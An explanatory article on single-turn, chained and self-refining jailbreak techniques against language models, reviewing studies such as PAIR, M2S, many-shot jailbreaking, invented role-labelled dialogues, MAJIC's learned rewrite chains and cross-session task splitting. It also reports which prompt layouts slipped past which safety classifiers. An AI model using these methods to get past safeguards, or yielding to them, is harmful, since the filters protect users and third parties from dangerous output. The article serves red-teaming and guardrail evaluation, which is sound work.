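# Chained and self-refining single-turn jailbreaks, and how to test guardrails against them

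## One-shot jailbreaks and the ways to go beyond them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some people write jailbreaks to get that help, while red teamers write them so that the developer can find weaknesses before others exploit them. The simplest jailbreak is one-shot, with a single prompt and a single answer. Attackers can also pack several steps into one prompt, link several prompts together, or have software rewrite a failed prompt and send it again. How much these techniques help against modern safeguards is an open question, and inconsistent terminology makes it harder to answer.

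A guardrail is any safeguard against harmful output, and it can be applied in three places. In refusal training, developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. An input filter, usually a separate, smaller classifier, checks the prompt. An output filter checks the answer while the model writes it or just afterwards. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters both prompts and answers, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Its classifiers grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity, and an optional classifier checks for jailbreak attempts. "Target model" means the model under attack and any guardrails around it.

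A failed attempt looks different depending on which safeguard stopped it. On Microsoft's service, a blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error. A blocked answer carries the marker "content_filter", and if the answer was being sent piece by piece, the sender keeps whatever arrived before the filter acted. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers building on Claude, lists three kinds of failure. When a classifier interrupts an answer, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal", a policy category and a short explanation. Input that fails validation produces a 400 error. When the model itself declines, the sender gets ordinary prose. An attacker with programming access therefore learns something from most failures, and some attack methods depend on that information.

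### Judges, success rates and budgets

Suppose a theatre runs a chatbot about its season of twenty murder mysteries, and the developer has told it never to name a culprit. The culprits' names stand in for harmful content. A visitor tries to get the name for each play, using at most five prompts per play, and succeeds for nine plays. Her attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests for which the attack works, is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Her query budget, the number of prompts she may send to the target for each request, is five.

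A judge, which is a person or a model that scores the responses, decides what counts as getting the name. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Two judges can report different results for the same chatbot and the same visitor's prompts. A strict judge at the theatre checks each name against the script and finds nine successes. A lax judge counts every reply that contains no refusal, including five in which the chatbot rambled about alibis or named the wrong butler, and reports 14 out of 20, or 70%.

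Measured attack success rates (ASRs) vary just as widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each and found an ASR of 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. Manual review of the answers put it at about 42%. An ASR means little unless it is reported with the judge and the query budget.

The judge evaluates an attack afterwards for the researcher or attacker, whereas a guardrail acts on live traffic. The two are sometimes confused because the same software can fill either role. For example, Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as their judge, and other researchers have attacked a later version of it as a guardrail.

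### One turn or several

In a single-turn attack, the final prompt works on its own in a fresh conversation. A multi-turn attack depends on several exchanges in the same conversation. For example, a theatre visitor might ask a chatbot about the set, then about the last act, then about who is still on stage when the lights go down, basing each question on the previous answer.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, set out the difference in symbols. Let C be the fixed context, such as the developer's instructions, P₁, P₂, P₃ the user's prompts and A₁, A₂, A₃ the model's answers. In a conversation the third answer depends on everything before it:

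A₃ = LLM(C, P₁, A₁, P₂, A₂, P₃)

If the attacker puts all three prompts into one message, there is a single answer:

A = LLM(C, P₁, P₂, P₃)

The input no longer contains the intermediate answers, so the attacker cannot read A₁ before writing P₂. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, most of the logic of a single-turn attack is in the prompt itself. In a multi-turn attack, it is in a series of decisions about what to send, how to use earlier responses, when to retry or change direction, and when to stop.

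In 2024 that difference looked very large. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red teamers to attack four defences built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, alter the model's internal activations. LAT is a form of adversarial training, and DERTA trains the model to refuse later in a response as well as at the start. None of the targets had separate input or output filters. For each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, a red teamer had at most 30 minutes in a chat window. If the first attempt only partly worked or a reviewer rejected it, a second or third person could start afresh. The paper compares the results with those of six automated single-turn attacks.

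| Defence | Human red teamers | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract's summary, over 70% success against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks, fits LAT and CYGNET. It doesn't fit RR, where human attackers succeeded about half the time, or DERTA, where the success rate was never in single digits under this set of attacks. CYGNET's automated figures come from the paper that introduced the defence, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human ones. The gap between human and automated success rates is still wide in every row.

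It is harder to say what caused the difference. The human attackers had several turns, but they also had human ingenuity, a choice of temperature (the setting for how much randomness goes into an answer) and no cap on queries within the half hour. The automated attacks had neither human ingenuity nor a choice of temperature, and their limits were on steps or computation. Of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench, 91.62% took more than one turn. That is consistent with the extra turns causing the difference, but nobody in the study was limited to one turn, so it cannot show how the same people would have done under that limit. The researchers proposed either restricting the humans to one turn or distilling the multi-turn attacks into one turn as follow-ups.

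They also released the successful attacks as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or about 5.4 prompts per conversation. The public version leaves out the model's answers and the most sensitive material.

### Where the question comes from

Ha and colleagues' method, multi-turn-to-single-turn conversion (M2S), repacks the user's side of an MHJ conversation as one prompt. With the best of three formats, the single prompt succeeded more often than the original conversation on all four models they tested. Five of the seven authors worked at AIM Intelligence, a company that tests and guards language models. On 19 May 2025 the company published a short summary of the paper, *Quick-Take One-Shot is Enough*. In a list of limitations and open questions, the company wrote that the paper "doesn't tackle chaining or self-refining single-turn attacks yet".

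That is all AIM Intelligence wrote on the matter. None of the seven entries in the paper's limitations section mentions chaining or self-refinement. The closest is a remark that real attackers adapt their prompts as they go, with a call for "adaptive prompt-generation agents" to give a more realistic picture than the best of three fixed formats. That leaves one line in a company's digest, which defines neither term and can be read in at least three ways. "Self-refining" might describe a response in which the model improves its own draft, or an attack that improves itself between attempts, and "chaining" is no more precise.

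### Three processes under one phrase

In-prompt iteration takes place within one message and one response. The attacker asks for several steps in order, or for a draft followed by a revision. Later steps can build on earlier ones because a language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and all the text so far. In the notation of Chao and colleagues, the probability of a response is the product of terms of the form q(xₙ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ₊ᵢ₋₁), where the first n tokens are the prompt and the rest are the response. If the model declines the first step, that refusal becomes part of the text that the second step depends on. The attacker can plan for a refusal in general terms when writing the prompt, but cannot respond to the actual refusal.

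Chaining has two forms. In the first, an attacker rewrites a request several times before sending it, starting each time from the previous version. For example, the theatre's visitor turns her question into a riddle and then translates the riddle into French. The target model receives only the final version, so the guardrail's reaction plays no part in the rewriting. In the second form, the attacker sends several prompts in separate conversations and carries the answer from each into the next. A refusal can break this kind of chain, and a fixed chain has no procedure for adapting to a refusal. If the prompts share one conversation, so that the model's earlier answers remain in its context, the attack is multi-turn.

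Refinement methods query the target repeatedly and use each failed attempt to revise the prompt. The standard early example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model called the attacker model writes a jailbreak prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, the response and the score, and writes a new prompt. The method depends on this feedback, which includes the guardrail's refusals.

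Refinement also needs to be distinguished from independent repetition, in which an attacker makes fresh attempts without using anything from earlier failures. Figures from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* show that repetition can succeed across a hundred attempts, even though Anthropic tells developers that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. A refinement loop also makes many attempts, so some of its successes might have come from repetition alone.

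### Why the single-turn label hides the effort

In PAIR, the attacker model keeps the whole history of failures, but the target answers each prompt "without context or history". A prompt that succeeds after ninety-nine failures therefore still counts as single-turn, because it doesn't depend on the target having seen the earlier attempts. Another person could paste it into a new chat and send it once, though it might fail that time because models usually sample their answers with some randomness.

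The convention is reasonable for some purposes. A filter that checks one message at a time receives the same text whether the attacker found it by luck or after a week of searching. The attacker also does not always have to repeat the search for each new model. Of the prompts that PAIR found against GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, an open model, though none worked on Claude 2.

The label "single-turn" is a poor guide to effort. In their main experiments, Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 queries per harmful request, from 30 parallel streams of three rounds each. They compared it with GCG, which uses access to the model's internals to search for effective strings of tokens, and allowed GCG about 256,000 queries per request. Both methods produce single-turn attacks. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna and GCG on 56%, even though GCG used far more queries. Both methods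 were also among the six automated attacks in the MHJ study. Its "single-turn" column therefore already included a refinement loop, so the comparison with human red teamers was not between a single attempt and many.

Researchers disagree about which attacks count as multi-turn. In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) count an attack as multi-turn if it involves at least two queries with their responses, or if the attacker coordinates several conversations towards one goal. They exclude single prompts that contain an invented dialogue, and attacks that run as one query after offline preparation, which would leave M2S out. Yet they include TAP, which grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, although its final prompt can work on its own. They classify an attack by the search that produced it, whereas the older convention considers only the final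 prompt, so a developer who uses the older convention to report a 2% ASR "against single-turn attacks" may have sent one prompt per request or a quarter of a million.

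## Several steps inside one prompt

M2S, the method Ha and colleagues use, is the simplest way to put several steps into one prompt. It arranges the user's turns from a conversation as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a piece of code. The conversion follows a fixed rule, so the attacker doesn't need a language model to rewrite the turns.

As with any in-prompt iteration, later steps can still build on earlier ones. But with the converted prompt, the model receives all the questions at once, whereas in a conversation it answers the first before the second is asked.

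If the theatre's visitor puts her questions about the set, the last act and the people left on stage into one message, the chatbot and any filter that reads the message have all three questions before the reply begins. But an input filter then has only one chance to stop her, instead of the three it would have had with separate messages.

Some evidence suggests that the gradual approach matters. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines a model's internal activations under Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that begins with innocuous questions and escalates by referring to the model's own replies. After several turns, the activations suggested that the model represented its output as less harmful than when it received the same request in a single turn. This may be because no individual turn contains anything explicitly harmful, so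 the activations stay in a "benign" region until the model has all the context it needs. If so, putting every turn into one message should weaken the attack.

### One conversation against three layouts

Ha and colleagues tested this on the 537 conversations in the MHJ dataset, with four target models and one run per model. They scored responses with StrongREJECT, which rates each from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and counted 0.25 or more as a success. They chose that cut-off to match human labels. They also gave the prompts to Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, and recorded how often it classified them as safe.

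| Target | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (passed as safe) | 66.1 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 71.0 |

The paper's headline claim is that single-turn prompts outperform the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure comes from the last column for GPT-4o, where the converted prompt has three attempts at each request and the conversation has one. On both Llama-3-70B and Llama Guard, every individual layout did worse than the original, and only the best of three did better. Across the four language models, six of the twelve single-layout results are above the original, one of them by 0.1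 percentage points, and six are below it.

An attacker who picked one layout at random would have gained about 2 points on average over the original conversation, while keeping the best result from all three gained 11. Most of the reported advantage therefore comes from having three tries. A fair comparison would also replay each original conversation three times and keep the best result, but the paper doesn't report one. With 537 conversations, each percentage also has a sampling error of up to about four points either way, which is as large as some of the differences in the table.

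The appendix gives stronger support for flattening, with results on two more datasets, CoSafe and ATTACK_600. On both, the code layout beat the original conversation on all four models, including Llama-3-70B (54.0% against 46.0% on CoSafe, 71.7% against 63.8% on ATTACK_600). Across all three datasets, it won eleven of twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.6 points, with one attempt on each side. This is the paper's strongest evidence that flattening itself helps an attacker, although it is easier to pick the code layout as the winner after seeing the results.

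Two features of the set-up may exaggerate even this smaller effect. First, the judge scored only the final answer in the original conversations, whereas a reply to a converted prompt can answer every turn, which gives the judge more text in which to find something harmful. Second, the red teamers wrote their turns in response to defended versions of Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4o then received those same turns regardless of its own replies. A person attacking GPT-4o directly would have adapted, so the experiment can't show that one prompt is as good as a live human attacker with several turns.

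Flattening looks worse when Ha and colleagues count only responses with a perfect score of 1.0. By that measure, ten of the twelve single-layout results on MHJ fell below the original. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of perfect scores dropped from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, depending on the layout. Converted prompts often got some harmful help from the model, but they got the most harmful answers less often than the original did.

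### The same requests keep failing

The results also show how much an attacker gains by trying another layout after one has failed. If the three layouts failed independently of each other on GPT-4o, the probability of all three failing on a given request would be the product of their failure rates:

0.186 × 0.318 × 0.142 ≈ 0.008

If the three layouts succeeded independently of each other, at least one would succeed on about 99% of requests, and all three would fail on only four or five of the 537 conversations. In the actual results, at least one succeeded on 89.0%, and all three failed on about 59 conversations. The 89.0% is much closer to the code layout's own success rate of 85.8%, which would also be the combined rate if the bulleted and numbered lists had succeeded only where the code layout did.

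| Target | Best single layout | Best of three, observed | Best of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 89.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.1 | 70.6 | 94.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.8 | 95.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6 | 95.5 | 99.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.5 | 71.0 | 92.5 |

So failures cluster on the same requests, on every target. The calculation doesn't show why. The model may refuse certain topics in any layout, the original turns may have been weak, or the model may have complied so vaguely that the judge gave a low score each time. Whatever the cause, a tester who tries three layouts of the same text has run far fewer than three independent tests. Researchers have since used software to evolve new layouts, but a new layout adds little if it succeeds only on the requests where the old ones did.

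### Tactics and length

MHJ labels each conversation with the tactics the red teamer used, and Ha and colleagues looked for tactics that did better or worse when the conversation was flattened into a single prompt. They counted a gain when the score rose from 0 in the conversation to at least 0.75 in the single prompt, and a loss when the reverse happened. Adding irrelevant instructions as a distraction had the highest rate of gains, at 12 of 39 appearances. Telling the model not to apologise gained in 6 of 21, and insisting that it comply gained in 23 of 82.

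Telling the model to carry on from its own refusal tops the list of losses. That makes sense, since a single prompt contains no earlier refusal, but the ranking rests on one loss in 18 appearances, and the same tactic gained in two. Invented moral dilemmas, second on the list, lost in 4 of 77 appearances and gained in 13. Each of the 26 tactics gained more often than it lost. The paper concludes that some tactics depend on the back-and-forth of a conversation, which may well be true, but these counts are too small to establish it.

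The prompts also became much shorter. MHJ conversations averaged 2,732 tokens and their converted versions 1,096, a drop of 60%. The drop was 72% on CoSafe and 84% on ATTACK_600. Much of this reduction comes from leaving out the model's answers, which count towards the length of a conversation.

The saving in processing is larger, because a model normally reads the whole conversation again at every turn. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, works this out. If each user turn has U tokens and each answer R tokens, the input at turn k is kU + (k − 1)R, and the total over n turns is

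n(n + 1)/2 · U + n(n − 1)/2 · R

whereas the converted prompt needs only about nU. For five turns of 200 tokens with answers of 300, that is 6,000 tokens against 1,000. Cheap prompts allow more attempts for the same money, so part of the practical value of M2S may lie in volume.

### Examples and task lists

M2S discards the model's side of the conversation, but other single-prompt methods make it up. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills one long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports tests with up to 256 such exchanges. The model still refused after a handful, but beyond a certain number, harmful answers became steadily more common. The demonstration used Claude 2.0, and the method also worked on other companies' models.

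Anthropic attributes the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. The harmful answer's negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the answer is under the model, follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples multiplies this value by the same factor. Harmless tasks improved with more examples along the same kind of curve. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates the power law on Llama 3.1 8B.

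The attack often needed fewer examples on larger models, which tend to be better at in-context learning. Training the model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of examples required. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

In *SequentialBreak*, Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2024) hid one harmful request among ordinary tasks in a single prompt. They wrote six templates, two each for a set of exam-style questions, an unfinished dialogue and a game with levels. They tested 100 harmful requests on six models of the time, with one query per request. With GPT-4o as judge, 32 of the 36 combinations of template and model had a success rate of at least 80%, but one dialogue template reached only 35% on Llama-3 and one game template only 34% on Vicuna.

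These figures cover each template separately, unlike the M2S headline. Saiem and colleagues also assessed the responses more carefully, extracting the answer to the harmful item and sending only that to the judge. Their comparison with other attacks is less even. They allowed PAIR, the refinement method described earlier, at most ten queries per request, saying they wanted a low-cost comparison, and it reached 10% on Llama-3. The "single query" they report for their own method doesn't include the work of writing the templates.

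Success also depended on details unrelated to the content of the request. On Llama-3, lengthening the game from three levels to seven raised the success rate from 57% to 78%. Moving the harmful item within the sequence changed the rate from 2% to 80%, and it was lowest when the item came first. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that, in long prompts padded with harmless text, the beginning was the best place for the harmful item. The two studies used different models and different kinds of filler, so neither result looks like a general rule. Position mattered in both, so a test that keeps the harmful item in one place can greatly understate or overstate a model's weakness.

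### Invented conversations in 2026

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of simulated dialogue. Its software writes an entire conversation, including the assistant's side, and ends it with the harmful request. It then sends the conversation to the target in one call, with each turn labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The attack is single-turn because the target has had no earlier exchange. An ordinary chat window wouldn't allow this attack, because users can write only their own turns, but a programming interface may.

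They then compared three versions of the same attack on 50 HarmBench requests and four open models. The first contained only the final message. The second put the whole invented conversation into a single user message, much as M2S does with a real conversation, and the third kept the role labels. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete harmful instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

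| Format | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final message only | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| Whole conversation in one user message | 73.5% | 29.0% |
| Conversation with role labels | 97.5% | 90.0% |

The paper concludes that the attack works because of how the conversation is organised, not because of its surface content. Its figures suggest that both matter, since the flattened text did almost twice as well as the final message alone. The first row is also not a plain request. One of the four models, gpt-oss-120B, refused every direct request in the paper's main comparison but scored 48% in that row, presumably because the search had already reworded the final message.

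The last row has a more serious problem. The software had up to 100 attempts per request to find a dialogue that worked, and it always tested candidates with the role labels in place. This selected for dialogues that worked in that format, with no similar selection for the flattened versions. Separating the two effects would require a second search on flattened prompts, with the same limit of 100 attempts per request. Until then, the jump from 29% to 90% is an upper estimate of what the labels contribute.

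This may also explain why flattening reduced attack success so much here and so little in the M2S experiment. The MHJ conversations came from attacks on other models, so they were not specially suited to GPT-4o in either format. In both papers, flattening reduces success most when only the most harmful answers count.

The role-labelled dialogues worked better on some models than on others. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took the 40 that had earned the top score on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five commercial models. The share of responses scoring 4 or 5 was 90% on GPT-4o-mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether a model treats an invented history as real seems to depend a good deal on how its developer trained it. An attacker also doesn't necessarily need an elaborate search. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler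 Than You Think* (2025) argues that straightforward manipulation of the conversation's context can be enough to get past strong safeguards.

### Asking for a draft and a revision

None of these experiments isolates self-revision, one possible meaning of "self-refining single-turn attacks", in which one prompt asks the model to write an answer and then improve it. Some MHJ conversations may contain a request to improve an earlier answer, but Ha and colleagues didn't separate them from the rest. The tasks in *SequentialBreak* are separate and don't revise one another, and the examples in many-shot jailbreaking are complete before the model starts to write.

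Asking a model to revise its own draft could make it either more or less likely to comply. The many-shot findings suggest that compliant text in the context makes further compliance more likely, so a draft that goes a little too far could lead to a revision that goes further. But a refusal in the draft may make another refusal more likely, and revising gives the model another opportunity to decline. A useful experiment would send the same requests with and without the instruction to revise, and hold the length of the answer roughly constant. The judge would score the draft and the revision separately, because otherwise it could mistake a longer answer for a better one.

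### Same content, different structure

M2S and *ContextualJailbreak* both raise the question of whether a safeguard that stops content in one format will stop it in another. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) designed a dataset to answer it in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. Each prompt disguises a harmful request with a word-substitution code. They sent the text either whole or split across several turns, and labelled the responses of eight models by hand in 382 tests. On average, the single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split ones 24.1%.

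The averages differ little, but the single-turn and multi-turn versions often succeeded on different prompts. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt and none worked only over several turns.

These percentages are based on very small counts. Those for Claude 3 Opus match twelve successful attacks, of which five worked only over several turns, one worked only as a single prompt and six worked both ways. If structure made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt once and acknowledge that random variation could account for part of the effect. Confusion also partly explains GPT-3.5's resistance to the divided prompts, since it understood only 16.7% of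 them, compared with 25.0% of the single prompts.

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, provides better evidence. It repeated the comparison over three runs, using a loose definition of success that counted any StrongREJECT score above zero. When the prompt asked for an answer in cipher, 40% of single prompts and 27% of divided ones succeeded against Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 42% and 48% against a preview version of GPT-4. The standard errors were between one and three points, so either gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the prompt asked for an answer in Welsh, the success rate against the same GPT-4 model was 58% for single prompts and 4% for divided ones. Dividing a prompt therefore does affect the success rate, but not consistently in one direction.

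Filters can be just as inconsistent. Gibbs and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that uses a language model to screen messages. With GPT-4 as the screening model, it let through 51.8% of the single prompts and none of the divided ones. But it also blocked 96.1% of harmless requests written in the same code and divided the same way, so the second figure is little evidence that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

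Several studies from 2026 compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks that have the same goal but different wording. They are less informative about structure, because the more successful format may have had more effective wording. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than machine-written single prompts with the same harmful intents. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), DeepSeek-r1 resisted all 100 single-turn attacks but failed against 75.7% of attacks that spread the request over four turns, even with a monitor checking the sequence. Three other models with no single-turn failures also did worse over several turns, one by only 5 points.

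Other results from the same year show a much smaller gap. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one attacker model to use a single turn and another to use up to three. On the hardest tasks, the single-turn attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1% and the multi-turn attacker's at 77.4%, and the single-turn prompts ended up only about 70 tokens long. Most of the multi-turn advantage disappeared when each attacker could adapt to its own format. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) likewise found that, on average, about half the queries in a successful conversation were enough to recover its result.

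Averages can also hide where an advantage comes from. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that authorise payments, breaks its results down by technique. Attacks that used forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the other six categories, the two formats differed by only a handful of successes among thousands of attempts. An overall multi-turn success rate would have suggested a general weakness to multi-turn attacks, when the difference came mainly from forged receipts.

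If the same content can pass in one structure and fail in another, one defence is to convert every input to the same structure before checking it. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that rewrites each input as a plain English instruction and blocks the original if the model refuses the rewritten version. It reduced the success rate of two strong image-based attacks against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, but raised refusals of harmless inputs from 13% to 17%. They didn't report the same test for divided text prompts.

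Kim, a co-author of the M2S paper, trained safety classifiers on flattened conversations, which reduced the input by about 94% in each layout. Qwen3Guard caught 54.9% of attacks with full conversations and 93.8% with bulleted lists, but only 33.6% with numbered lists and 30.6% with code. Replacing bullets with numbers was therefore enough to make it miss most of the attacks. Llama Guard caught 75.1% with full conversations and less than 25% with every flattened layout. Nemotron caught 99.0% with full conversations and between 67.6% and 87.8% with flattened ones.

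## Chaining separate prompts

Both forms of chaining move the extra steps from a single prompt into separate prompts. Rewriting disguises the request, while splitting divides it so that no prompt contains all of it.

### Rewrites in sequence

A rewrite is a function that takes a prompt and returns another prompt. If M₁ and M₂ are two rewrites and p is the original request, applying M₁ and then M₂ gives

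p₂ = M₂(M₁(p))

Reversing the order gives M₁(M₂(p)), which may be a very different prompt. For example, the theatre's visitor could turn her question about the culprit into a riddle and then replace each letter with a number. If she replaces the letters first, her riddle-writing software receives a string of digits and may be unable to turn it into a riddle.

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a second rewrite helps by applying all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple rewrites to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model, all old by late 2026. The tests used no feedback from the target and no search for a better version.

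A pair of rewrites counted as successful if traces of both survived in the final prompt and the prompts with both traces succeeded more often than either rewrite alone. Only 5–14% of the 132 pairs passed (roughly 7 to 18), depending on the model. No pair outperformed both of its rewrites on all three models.

Most of the rewrites were weak on their own. They averaged 11.9% on DeepSeek, 14.8% on GPT-3.5 and 7.0% on GPT-4, but one reached 63.1%, 69.9% and 46.6%. Putting a weaker rewrite before this strong one produced chains that did much better than the weaker rewrite but worse than the strong one alone. Rewrites that scrambled individual characters did the most damage when they came first, and in many of those chains no prompt kept traces of both rewrites.

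The 5–14% figure is a rough estimate. Bugnot and colleagues set aside about half the pairs because too few prompts kept both traces, so the share among the pairs they compared is about twice as high. The chained success rate covers only the prompts that kept both traces, while the rate for a single rewrite covers all 520, so the two rates describe different sets of requests. A pair also passed if it beat its parts by any margin. At a 10% success rate on 134 prompts (the median number for DeepSeek), the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a few pairs could have passed by chance.

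### Learning which rewrite should follow

A pair that does badly on average could still be useful on the requests that resist its first rewrite. Qi, Shao and colleagues, in *MAJIC*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, built an attack that learns where this happens. Before it contacts the target, the software practises on a small open model with 50 harmful requests. Whenever rewrite i fails, an attacker model applies rewrite j to the failed prompt, and the software records how often that works:

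Aᵢⱼ = (successes of j after i failed) / (failures of i)

Suppose the theatre's visitor practises on another chatbot, and her riddles fail 40 times. When she translates the failed riddles into French, 12 of them work, and when she rewrites them as letters, 4 work. The entry for French is therefore 0.30 and the entry for letters is 0.10. The softmax formula then turns each row of entries into probabilities, so after a failed riddle she would be more likely to try French than a letter.

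During the real attack, the software adjusts the table after each attempt. If M is the table of probabilities, the update is

new Mᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ + α[r + γ maxₖ Mⱼₖ − Mᵢⱼ]

Here r is the reward for the latest attempt, α is the learning rate, and γ sets how much the best available step after j counts. An entry rises if the step worked or if it leads to a rewrite that is likely to work. MAJIC lies between a fixed chain and a refinement loop because the target's response influences which rewrite comes next.

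Qi and colleagues tested it on the 400 requests in HarmBench and compared it with six other attacks, including PAIR.

| Target | MAJIC | Best of the six others | PAIR | MAJIC's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.2% | 55.2% | 51.5% | 7.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.5% | 62.2% | 31.2% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.5% | 65.5% | 44.2% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 84.7% | 32.7% | 13.1 |
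| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 29.5 |

Much of this success comes from repeated attempts. On GPT-4o, MAJIC succeeded on 12.25% of requests with one query and 95.75% with up to 40. The learned order also made a large difference. With the same pool of rewrites, a fixed order reached 68.5% on GPT-4o and a random order 65.2%. Both versions also lacked the live updates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning the order beforehand from that of adapting it to the target.

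MAJIC's saving in queries is harder to judge. On GPT-4o, it averaged 13.1 queries per request, against 25.7 for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest rival on that model. These averages seem to include every failure at the full query limit, since an attack that never succeeded against Claude averages exactly 80. MAJIC's limit appears to have been 40. If so, a successful request took about 12 queries with MAJIC and 16 with AutoDAN-Turbo, and most of the gap in the averages comes from how often each attack failed and how many queries each failure added.

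The two studies are compatible because Bugnot and colleagues gave each pair one attempt per request and measured whether the pair did better on average, while MAJIC could make up to 40 attempts to find a sequence that suited the request. A useful control would use the same 40 queries on fresh versions of the single best rewrite to show how much of the gain depends on chaining.

### Splitting a task across conversations

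Suppose the theatre's visitor tries a decomposition attack by opening three new chats. In one she asks who is on stage in the last scene, in another which characters have a key to the library, and in the third who changes costume before the interval. She never asks who the culprit is, but she can work out the name from the answers.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, describe it in symbols. The target gives answers x₁, …, xₖ to k separate questions, and a composer C, which can be a person or another model, combines them:

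z = C(x₁, …, xₖ)

The composer works outside the target, so the target's output filter never checks z, the only text that contains the harmful result. In this form the attacker can write all the questions in advance. In other forms, later prompts use earlier answers or work on files that earlier prompts produced.

Whether this counts as a jailbreak is debatable, since the target may never give an answer that its developer wanted it to refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to misuse this way. Their attacker has two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly complies. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part, which the attacker gives to the capable model, and an easy but harmful part, which the attacker gives to the weak one.

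In the main experiment, models had to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, in 300 variations, and GPT-4 judged the results. Llama 2 70B succeeded 2.0% of the time in one attempt and 3.3% when it did both halves of the task itself. Claude 3 Opus scored zero both ways because it refused. When the two models split the task, they succeeded 42.7% of the time. Having one model do both halves is an important control because it shows that splitting the task did little unless the harmful half could go to a different model.

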